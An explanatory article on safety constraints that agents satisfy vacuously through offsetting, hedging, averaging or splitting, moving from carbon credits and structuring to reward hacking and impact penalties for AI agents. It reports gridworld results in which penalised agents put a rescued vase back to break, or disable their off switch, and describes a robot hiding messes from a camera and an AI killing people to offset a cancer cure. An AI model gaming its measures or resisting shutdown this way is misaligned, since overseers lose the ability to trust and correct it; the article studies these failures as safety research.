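# Safety constraints that agents can satisfy vacuously by hedging, offsetting or splitting

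## What does it mean to satisfy a safety constraint vacuously?

A safety constraint requires an agent to keep some measured quantity within a limit. The agent may be a company, a bank or an AI system, and the quantity may be tonnes of pollution, dollars of risk or how much a robot changes a room. People use the quantity as a stand-in for the harm they want to prevent. Compliance is vacuous when an agent brings the quantity within the limit by cancelling part of it, averaging it away or dividing it up, while the harm stays about as great as it would be without the rule.

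Suppose a factory emits 100 units of pollution a year, and a new rule limits it to 10 units of net pollution, meaning its emissions minus any clean-up it pays for elsewhere. The factory leaves its process unchanged and buys 90 units of credit from clean-up projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Its reported net pollution is now 100 − 90 = 10 units, so it complies with the rule, but the air is as dirty as before.

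Let x stand for everything the agent does, u(x) for what the agent gets out of it (profit, for the factory), g(x) for the measured quantity, and h(x) for the target harm, which the rule exists to prevent. The agent chooses x to maximize u(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c, where c is the limit. The harm h is not part of the agent's problem, but whoever wrote the rule cares about it and hopes that lowering g will lower h too.

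A rule is vacuous in a setting where the agent can always bring g down to c by adding extra actions that leave u and h unchanged. Such a rule does nothing. Let x₀ be what the agent would do with no rule. If the agent adds these actions to x₀ until g is within the limit, the new plan is permitted and still gives the agent u(x₀). That was the most it could get even without the rule, so no other permitted plan beats it. The harm is still h(x₀).

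Whether an agent satisfies a rule vacuously can depend on the setting as well as the rule's wording, because hedging, offsetting and splitting are rarely free. Say the factory earns 5 dollars for each unit it emits and has to cut or offset 90 units. If a credit costs 1 dollar, the factory buys 90 credits for 90 dollars, because cutting 90 units would lose it 450 dollars. If a credit costs 6 dollars, the credits would cost 540 dollars, so the factory cuts its emissions instead.

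### The share of harm reduction delivered

Most real rules will fall somewhere between useless and fully effective, so it helps to have a number. Let h₀ be the harm with no rule, h₁ the harm once the agent has responded to the rule, and h₂ the harm if the agent had met the limit by reducing the harm itself, with no cancelling moves. Then:

share delivered = (h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ − h₂)

For the factory this is (100 − 100) / (100 − 10) = 0. If 30 of the 90 credits had paid for clean-ups that would not otherwise have happened (a condition called additionality), the harm would be 70 and the share 30/90, or one third. If all 90 were additional, the share would be 1 and there would be little to object to. How far real carbon credits fall short of that is an empirical question. The share can also be negative. If cheap credits persuade the owners to add a production line, so that the factory emits 120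 and buys 110 worthless credits, the share is −20/90 because the rule has increased the harm.

The ratio has two weaknesses. Someone has to estimate h₀ and h₂, because both describe worlds that did not happen. The ratio is also undefined if the agent would have stayed under the limit anyway, because h₀ then equals h₂. The rule changes nothing in that case either, but the agent hasn't evaded it. Engineers who verify hardware and software use "vacuous" in a sense closer to this case, for a requirement that holds only because the situation it covers never comes up.

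### Hedging, offsetting, averaging and splitting

Hedging means taking a second position that cancels the effect of a first. The glossary of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, defines it as taking a futures position opposite to one held in the cash market. Hedging of this kind is ordinary prudence, but it becomes a way around a rule when the rule requires the first position. Suppose an executive must hold 100 of her company's shares so that she loses money when the shareholders do. If she bets against 100 shares elsewhere, she still owns the required shares, but the two positions cancel and she loses nothing when the price falls.

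The factory was offsetting, which means adding an action whose effect cancels that of an earlier one in the rule's accounts (100 − 90 = 10). Offsetting resembles hedging, but the executive's exposure really is zero, whereas the factory's effects cancel only in the accounts.

An agent can exploit averaging only when a rule limits the average harm across many cases. Suppose the limit is 1, and an agent causes no harm in nine cases and 10 units of harm in the tenth. The agent complies because the average is (9 × 0 + 10) / 10 = 1, but the person in the tenth case suffers ten times the limit. When the average is taken over the episodes or prompts that an AI system handles, such a rule is an expected-cost constraint.

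Splitting means dividing an activity into parts that each fall below a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 might try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. This is an offence under American law, called structuring. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the offence covers transactions at one or more institutions, on one or more days, so long as the purpose is to evade the report. The manual also warns against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. The offence depends on purpose because an innocent customer and a launderer can make the same deposits. Vacuous compliance, defined through u, g and h, does not depend on purpose, so a training algorithm with no intentions can produce it.

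Companies have used the same trick on ownership. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes the "orphan subsidiary" of 1980s Britain. A parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its group accounts if it owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. So the parent would take 50% of the shares and its bank the other 50%. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent stayed at the threshold on both tests while holding two thirds of the board's votes, and it could keep the subsidiary's debts hidden from its own shareholders.

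### Gross and net quantities

A gross quantity adds up amounts without regard to sign, while a net quantity lets positive and negative amounts cancel. Positions of +100 and −100 total 200 gross and 0 net.

Rules on net quantities fail when the accounts record a cancellation that didn't actually happen, as with the factory's credits. Rules on gross quantities, such as the executive's, fail when the accounts leave out a real cancellation. Her rule counts the 100 shares she owns but not the bet that removes their risk.

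A gross rule that sets a maximum, rather than a minimum as above, also ignores offsets, but this makes it too strict. A factory that pays for 90 units of real, additional clean-up would still have a count of 100, so the rule gives it no reason to pay. Switching a rule from net to gross therefore stops fake offsets but also discourages genuine ones.

An average behaves like a net quantity because the safe cases cancel the unsafe ones. Splitting is a separate fault that arises because the rule applies to each deposit alone. Counting gross instead of net would not fix it, since the total is $18,000 either way.

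For AI agents that work through long tasks, *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a definition of violation that addresses both offsetting and splitting. A run counts as unsafe from the moment a prohibited step occurs, even if the agent later repairs the damage. A run can also count as unsafe when every step is permitted, if the steps together produce an unacceptable state. The drawback is that an agent that repairs the damage it caused gets the same label as one that doesn't.

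### Violation, concealment and Goodhart's law

An open violator leaves g above c and accepts the consequences. McBarnet, writing about tax, distinguishes this non-compliance from "committed" compliance (paying willingly), "capitulative" compliance (paying and grumbling) and "creative" compliance, which meets the letter of the law but defeats the policy behind it. In her best example, the British government proposed to put value added tax on domestic fuel, and some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a commercial enterprise, and sold the institution hot water, which was not taxed. The institution's own purchases of taxed fuel (g) fell to zero, its rooms stayed as warm as before (u), and the government collected nothing (h).

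Concealment also differs from vacuous satisfaction, because the concealer leaves g above the limit and falsifies the report of it. TBIJ (2024), a British investigative newsroom, makes a similar distinction in tax between evasion, which involves dishonesty and deception, and avoidance, which follows the letter of the law but undermines its purpose. One practical way to tell concealment from vacuous satisfaction is to give an auditor complete and honest records, since only the vacuous complier would pass the audit.

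This line is not always clear, because what a law requires is often arguable. As McBarnet points out, creative compliance is only a claim to compliance until a court has ruled. The British tax authority reports in its guidance, *Introduction to tax avoidance*, that it wins around nine in ten of the avoidance cases that reach court, so many schemes sold as legal turn out not to be.

The other difficulty is deciding what the rule measures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and covers the messes with material it cannot see through. The robot is hiding a violation if the rule counts all messes, but it complies fully, though vacuously, if the rule counts only messes in view of the camera.

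An agent can also violate a constraint without causing harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer service agent that must always verify a caller's identity. If the agent skips the check, it has broken the rule even when the caller turns out to be the account holder. The paper scores compliance and severity of harm separately. Some separation of this kind is necessary to detect vacuous compliance, which scores well on compliance and badly on harm.

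All of this belongs to a larger family of problems that goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The familiar version runs "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"; *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, list four mechanisms:

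- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: a link that held in the ordinary range breaks at extreme values.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks it.

Vacuous compliance most closely resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which falls under the third heading. Someone sets the metric directly and nothing else changes, as when a teacher changes the grades but the pupils have learned no more than before. In their basic version the regulator manipulates the metric, whereas in vacuous compliance the regulated agent does, so the fourth heading also applies.

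A proxy can fail even when the agent makes no cancelling move. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner, but is rewarded only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns no reward but is worth 2. The proxy ranks the worse plan higher only because it omits the bedroom and kitchen.

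They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from one behaviour to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Lowering the measured quantity without changing the harm h does not meet this definition by itself, but it makes such switches possible. Suppose one factory emits 50 and buys no credits, so its measured quantity and its harm are both 50. Another emits 100 and buys 90 worthless credits, so its measured quantity is 10, a fifth of the first factory's, even though its harm is 100, twice as much.

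In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) similarly distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. A delivered share of zero resembles the weak law, and a negative share resembles the strong one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur. An agent that can easily hedge, offset or split can create such a gap itself.

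### Agents, policies, rewards and penalties

Much of the AI work on this problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system through rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard account, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single conversation with a chatbot. The return is the sum of rewards from some point onward, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86.

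The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the state contains no record of the past, a reward that depends only on the state is the same whether the agent never touched a room or damaged it and then offset the damage by repairing it.

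Designers often use a penalty instead of a hard limit, so that the agent maximises u(x) − λg(x), where λ sets how much each unit of g lowers the agent's score. Amodei and colleagues suggested both forms for limiting an agent's side effects: a penalty on changing the environment, or a fixed "budget" of change. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines the impact penalty as λ times the distance between the present state and a baseline, which is the state that a safe default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced.

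Agents can also avoid penalties by hedging, offsetting or splitting, and they have reason to do more of it than under a limit. The factory bought only 90 credits to meet the limit of 10. If a charge of 6 dollars per net unit replaces the limit and credits sell for 1 dollar, the factory buys 100 credits, pays no charge, and emits as before. Without the credits, a factory that earns 5 dollars a unit would lose money on each unit it emitted, so the charge should have stopped its emissions altogether.

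## Why would an agent penalised for its impact undo its own work?

Designers add an impact penalty because they can't list everything that an agent should leave alone. A robot whose only task is to carry a box across a room will walk into a vase in its path if its designers left vases out of its reward. With an impact penalty, the robot loses reward for any change to its surroundings, so it goes round the vase and any other object in its way.

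However, doing the task also changes the world. If the robot's task is to save a vase that would otherwise break, the unbroken vase is a difference between the world with the robot and the world without it. The robot is penalised for that difference as long as it lasts, and it can end the penalty by letting the vase break after all.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step t:

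reward = r_t − β·d(s_t; s′_t)

Here r_t is the reward for the task, β is the weight of the penalty, and d is the deviation of the present state s_t from the baseline s′_t. They prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks need irreversible changes. An agent banned from making such changes can't make an omelette, however large the reward, but a penalised agent will break the eggs if the reward exceeds the penalty.

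The designer must choose the formula's baseline and how to measure deviation from it. Both choices affect whether the robot breaks the vase.

### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state of the world when the agent began. It is easy to obtain, but the penalty then also covers changes the agent didn't cause.

Krakovna and colleagues show the consequence in their Sushi environment, a gridworld (a small grid of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time). A conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent's unrelated task is to reach a goal square for a reward of 50. Eaten sushi is a departure from the starting state, so some agents took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

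The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world as well, so the agent isn't penalised for it. The drawback is that working out what would have happened usually means simulating the environment.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which also compares acting with doing nothing, but only for the latest action. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing. Once the agent has changed something, its later actions are therefore compared against the changed world.

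### Three ways to measure deviation

All three measures that Krakovna and colleagues compared depend on what the agent could still do from a given state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance events, R is 0 if the agent can never get from x to y and γ^N otherwise, where γ is a discount factor and N is the smallest number of steps from x to y. With γ = 0.99, a state six steps away has a reachability of 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. With γ = 1, the "undiscounted" case, R is 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 for the rest.

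Unreachability is the simplest measure. It depends only on how hard it is to get from the present state to the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

The penalty is flawed because it can't exceed 1. Once an agent has broken one vase and can't get back to the baseline, it already receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a second vase adds nothing to it.

Relative reachability looks at every state s, and adds up how much harder each one is to reach than it would have been from the baseline:

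d = Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable, so it increases the penalty. Because the penalty uses max(x, 0), the positive part of x, the agent is penalised for losing options but gets no credit for gaining them. A variant uses the absolute value |x| instead, which penalises gains too.

Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and V_i(s) is the most that the agent could earn from state s if it pursued reward function i instead of its task:

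d = Σ_i |V_i(s′_t) − V_i(s_t)|

Relative reachability is a special case, in which each auxiliary reward pays for reaching one particular state. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), applies this measure to actions:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is what the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and acted as well as possible afterwards, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. These rewards need not relate closely to what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one gridworld five were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect.

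The penalty uses absolute values, which count gains as well as losses, to deter the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown can get more reward afterwards than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

### When putting the vase back pays

In the Vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving.

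The agent gets the reward of 50 when it rescues the vase and keeps it whatever happens to the vase later, but can earn it only once. In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said that in her first version the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back. She stopped this with a change she called a hack, arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

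Take the inaction baseline and discounted unreachability, with γ = 0.99. Suppose that the agent has rescued the vase, that 16 steps remain, and that without the agent the vase would already have broken. Suppose also that the agent needs six steps to reach the baseline state: it has to put the vase back, let it fall, and return to where it would have been standing. (The step counts are invented, but 0.99 is the discount in the experiment.)

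If the agent leaves the vase alone, it stays six steps from the baseline and the deviation is 1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.0585 at every step. Over 16 steps that comes to

16 × 0.0585 = 0.936

If it puts the vase back, it gets one step closer to the baseline each time, and the deviation shrinks to zero and stays there:

0.0490 + 0.0394 + 0.0297 + 0.0199 + 0.0100 + 0 + … = 0.148

With β = 10, the agent ends up with 50 − 9.4 = 40.6 if it leaves the vase safe and 50 − 1.5 = 48.5 if it breaks it.

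The reward of 50 appears in both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent compares penalties of 0.936β and 0.148β, and the second is smaller for every positive β. If a designer saw the broken vase, decided that the penalty was too weak and raised β, the agent would have more reason to break the vase. At β = 100, the penalty for leaving the vase safe is 94, which is more than the reward for rescuing it. The penalty for rescuing the vase and then breaking it is 15, which leaves a net reward of 35.

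A cost of movement can protect the vase, because offsetting then has a price. If each of the six steps costs c and n steps remain (at least six), the full trip beats standing still only when

6c < β(0.0585n − 0.148)

With c = 1 and n = 16, this requires β to be above about 7.6. The vase is safer when the agent rescues it late, because fewer steps remain in which the agent could avoid the penalty by undoing the rescue.

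The designer could also change the reward. Suppose the 50 were spread over the steps, so that the agent received 50/16 = 3.1 for each step on which the vase was intact. Breaking it would lose 3.1 a step to save 0.59 (at β = 10), so the agent would leave it alone. Krakovna favoured this kind of solution in the interview. She thought the reward in the Vase environment was badly designed, and that the reward function could specify that the vase should stay in one piece, while the impact penalty covers what the agent should not do.

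Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out how much the reward function would have to include for this to work. Somebody who wants a cure for cancer wants it because people will live longer and do things with their lives, and it's hard to write all of that into a reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no firm answer. I think this is a serious objection to the whole approach, since designers use impact penalties precisely when they can't write down everything they care about.

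### What trained agents did with the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the incentive in a 2019 revision of their paper. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates the table as it learns. Each agent explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then followed its table for 1,000 more. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

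For each penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the highest performance score, which the agent never saw. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it behaved in the way they were trying to prevent. The Vase results were as follows.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | keeps vase safe | puts it back | keeps vase safe |
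| Unreachability, undiscounted | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, positive part | keeps vase safe | puts it back | keeps vase safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute value | keeps vase safe | puts it back | keeps vase safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, positive part | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe |
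| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute value | keeps vase safe | puts it back | keeps vase safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, positive part | keeps vase safe | mixed | keeps vase safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute value | keeps vase safe | puts it back | keeps vase safe |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability lowered the score to 0. These penalties caused harm, since the vase would almost always have been safe without them. Krakovna and colleagues chose β using the hidden score, which favoured the penalties, but no value on their list prevented the harm with these two. This fits the arithmetic above, where β cancels out.

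The agent avoided offsetting some of the time under attainable utility with the positive part. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because the learning algorithm had not converged, so the result is weak evidence that the measure itself is safer.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their own code. Their agent earned 1 for rescuing the vase, and lost 2 on a hidden score if it then put the vase back. Discounted relative reachability and AUP with an inaction baseline both put it back, while an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty and AUP with the stepwise baseline did not. Most of these agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, rather than learning by trial and error, so the behaviour isn't specific to one training method. But Turner and colleagues borrowed the vase scenario from Krakovna's paper, so their result is weak evidence about other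 situations.

Gridworlds are good for isolating an incentive because they have so few squares that anyone can see what the agent ought to do and why it did something else. But they don't show how often a more capable system would offset in a realistic setting. The agents in both studies could use a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing, but outside a simulation even "doing nothing" is hard to define. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is infeasible for anything much larger than a gridworld.

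Small environments can also produce results by accident. In the Sushi environment, with the starting-state baseline, the agents penalised using relative reachability and attainable utility interfered and scored 0, but the agent penalised using unreachability did not interfere. It avoided interfering only because it couldn't return to the exact starting state whatever it did, so its penalty stayed at the maximum and didn't affect its choices.

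### Why some penalties leave the vase alone

The starting-state baseline passes the Vase test because the vase was intact at the start, but it has trouble with the Sushi test. Undiscounted relative reachability and the stepwise baseline avoid offsetting in more interesting ways.

Suppose there are ten states in which the vase is intact and ten in which it is broken. After the rescue, the agent can reach all twenty, because it can still break the vase. In the baseline world the vase has already broken, so the agent can reach only the ten broken states. Without discounting, each broken state contributes max(1 − 1, 0) = 0 to the penalty, and each intact state contributes max(0 − 1, 0) = 0. The penalty for the rescue is therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to offset.

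The measure needs both the positive part and undiscounted reachability. If the absolute value replaces the positive part, each of the ten intact states contributes |0 − 1| = 1, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 at every step until it breaks the vase. If reachability is discounted, the agent can still reach the broken states but takes longer to do so, and it is penalised slightly for the delay. Gaining the ten intact states doesn't offset this penalty, because the positive part sets gains to zero.

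The drawback of an undiscounted measure is that it penalises only irreversible changes, so an agent can leave any amount of mess behind as long as somebody could in principle clean it up. Using the positive part causes a separate problem with shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues also tested an environment in which the agent could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised with the positive-part versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled it, while those penalised with the absolute-value versions left it alone.

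Undiscounted unreachability passed both the vase and the off-switch tests, but failed one in which the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route involved pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. The agent couldn't return to its starting state whichever way it pushed the box, so the penalty was always the maximum and the agent took the shortest route. So no measure with the inaction baseline passed every test across the vase, sushi, box and off-switch environments.

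The stepwise baseline penalises the agent only once, when it takes the vase off the belt, because doing nothing at that moment would have let the vase break. At the next step, the vase is already off the belt and would stay there if the agent did nothing. Leaving it alone therefore incurs no penalty, while putting it back would incur a new one. Turner and colleagues describe the fault in the inaction baseline as penalising a single action many times, and the stepwise baseline corrects this fault.

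The stepwise baseline can work poorly when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash. Spilling coffee in the car is compared with that crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The baseline also discourages useful repair and can miss delayed effects, and Krakovna had stopped recommending it by the time of her interview.

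### Where the idea came from

The worry about offsetting predates the experiments. In a 2012 blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed defining an AI's impact by comparing the world in which it exists with the world in which it was never created. The comparison would use a huge number of measurements, such as countries' GDP and the number of cat pictures that people view each minute. He conceded that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos and hold those numbers steady. A commenter thought the penalty would encourage this, since an AI trying to make the world look as though it had never existed has a reason to use enormous power to cancel its own side effects.

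In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) turned the proposal into the formula U = u − μR, where u is the AI's goal and μR is a weighted penalty. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of measurements. The baseline is a world in which the AI never received its start signal, an early form of the inaction baseline. They don't discuss offsetting by name, but they note that an extremely powerful AI could set the measurements to whatever values it liked. They hoped that with millions or billions of measurements, the penalty would stop the AI before it became that powerful.

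In the best-known example of offsetting, an AI trying to have as little impact as possible cures cancer, notices that the death rate has fallen, and kills enough people to bring it back up. The example appears in Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated page from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, and may have originated there. In a variant, the AI gives each patient a cure that also kills them on the day they would have died anyway.

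Arbital also explains why exempting all the consequences of completing the task would not solve the problem. The exemption would remove the AI's reason to reverse a fall in deaths. But if the task is to paint cars pink, the AI could use paint made of self-replicating machines, and their spread would be exempt too. Separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones seems to require knowledge of what people value, which the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

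Filan adapted the pink car into one of his *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*. The owner of a newly painted car will notice the colour and tell people about it, and an agent could reduce its measured impact by tricking the owner into not noticing. Filan points out that rescuing a vase prevents an irreversible event, whereas painting the car causes one, because people can't easily unlearn what they have seen. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't penalise the agent for the rescue in the Vase environment, but only because the rescue is reversible, so it would probably not protect the car's owner from being tricked.

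In 2018, Turner made "no offsetting" a requirement for impact measures, citing Krakovna's vase example. He also described a version in which the agent plans the reversal in advance, for instance by building a device that rescues the vase and puts it back at the press of a button. He was unsure whether the cure that kills on schedule also counted as offsetting, and he later stopped endorsing the list of requirements as a way to grade impact measures. The stepwise baseline followed a few months after he proposed the requirement.

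*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends this kind of penalty from gridworlds to language-model agents that write code and play text-based games. Several weaker overseers, which can be smaller models, score each action the agent is considering, and the agent is penalised for the difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action in the same state. If the baseline action is to do nothing, an agent that has finished its work incurs no penalty for leaving it as it is.

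## Can an impact penalty stop offsetting and still allow repair?

The stepwise baseline stops an agent from putting the vase back because it takes everything the agent has already done as given. But that includes any damage, so if the agent has started something that would cause harm later, that harm is now what would happen by default, and the agent has no reason to prevent it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended going back to the inaction baseline for this reason. That baseline gives an agent a reason to repair delayed damage, but also a reason to let the rescued vase break. Nobody has yet found a baseline that permits repair and prevents offsetting without extra information about which effects the designer wants.

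### The open door

In one example, an agent has to go from a house to a store. It opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, but the agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Suppose that a broken vase costs the agent 10 if the vase would be whole in the baseline, and that closing the door costs it 1 in lost time. (The numbers are invented, and everything else that the agent changes is left out.)

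With the plain stepwise baseline, the agent gets no penalty for the broken vase. Just after the agent opens the door, the vase is still whole, as it would have been if the agent had stood still. The vase breaks when the agent walks away, but it would also have broken if the agent had stood still outside the open door.

Inaction rollouts are meant to catch delays like this. After each action, the designer simulates two futures. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and in the other it does nothing from the start. The penalty depends on how the two futures differ over time, as well as immediately after the action. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, but the simulation shows it breaking when it lands, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

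With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 10 when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future that follows this action and not in the one where the agent does nothing. However, closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce this penalty, and walking away doesn't add to it, because once the agent is outside, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing.

The inaction baseline compares the present with a world in which the agent never left the house. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 if the vase breaks and no penalty otherwise.

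| Baseline | Cost of leaving the door open | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 10 | 11 |
| Inaction | 10 | 1 |

Only the agent with the inaction baseline closes the door. The penalties in the table use the positive part. With absolute values, saving the vase would also count as a change from what would have happened, so the penalty for closing the door would be 11 and 21 in the two stepwise rows.

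Rollouts also penalize a careful agent too heavily. If the trip to the store is worth less than 10, the agent stays at home even though it would have closed the door.

In Krakovna's driving version of the example, an agent accelerates along a straight road towards a crossing where there will be a pedestrian. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would probably incur another penalty.

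Lindner and colleagues think part of the trouble is that the simulated agent can't do anything after its first action. An agent that jumps, for example, can't prepare to land. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next, so that an agent that planned to close the door would not be penalized for opening it. But this seems to work only if the agent is committed to its plan. If it can reconsider once it is outside, the stepwise baseline still lets it leave the door open without penalty.

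### Which effects should an agent undo?

The agent opened the door only to get to the store, and nobody wanted the draught. In the other task, rescuing the vase was the goal. Generalising from these cases, Lindner and colleagues argue that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something that was instrumental to the task, and undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing the task.

They suggest drawing this line with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The designer marks the goal on the graph. The agent may not interfere with anything the goal causes, but it may offset anything else. If the goal is a cure for cancer, the fall in deaths is an effect of the cure, so the agent may not offset it. The open door is a cause of reaching the store, not an effect, so the agent may close it.

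This rule gives the right answer in both cases, but somebody has to supply the graph, which is hard outside a gridworld. The rule also forbids the agent from correcting harmful consequences of the goal, such as a cure's dangerous side effect in some patients, because they are downstream of the goal. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to apply the idea to tasks with no single goal state, where an agent collects rewards along the way.

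Elapsed time may be a simpler but less precise way to tell harmful offsetting from useful repair. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, that short-term offsetting is often useful and rarely very harmful, whereas reversing something done long ago can do severe harm because people have since made decisions that depend on it. They consider having the agent plan a fixed number of steps and comparing that plan with doing nothing over the same steps. If the steps cover enough time to include the wind, the agent would close the door. But it could also put the vase back within those steps, and the comparison would leave out any later damage.

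### Letting the task reward decide

The 2020 paper proposes permitting all offsetting and relying on the task reward to protect the effects the designer wants. It combines this with the future-tasks method, a new way of measuring side effects that rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer earn reward from a future task of putting flowers in it.

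In a world without chance events, the extra reward at each step is

β · D · Σ_i F(i) · γ^max(n_i, n′_i)

F(i) is the probability that the future task will be to reach state i, and the paper gives every state the same probability. The agent would need n_i steps to reach that state from where it is now. A reference agent that has done nothing since the start would need n′_i steps. D is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before then. β is the weight on future tasks.

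Because the score uses the larger of the two step counts, the agent gains nothing by needing fewer steps than the reference agent. If γ is 0.99 and the reference agent needs 5 steps, an agent that needs 3 steps scores 0.99⁵ = 0.951 on that task, the same as one that needs 5. An agent that needs 8 steps scores 0.99⁸ = 0.923. This removes the reason to take somebody's sushi off a conveyor belt to keep it available for later.

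The new method still gives the agent a reason to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues show that, without chance events, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the positive part and an inaction baseline. Trained agents put the vase back under the discounted version of that penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the new method has the same fault.

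The experiments tested other side effects in five gridworlds, none of which contained the door or the vase on the conveyor belt, so the paper argues for its treatment of offsetting without testing it. In four of the gridworlds, the exact version of the method avoided both side effects and interference. The fifth, in which the agent collected three coins from among three boxes, was too large for the exact version, so a small neural network was used to estimate the values. With the network, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode on average, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

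That leaves the task reward. The paper proposes rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, and Krakovna defended this kind of reward in her interview.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects. Whether this happens depends on the sizes of the reward and the impact penalty.

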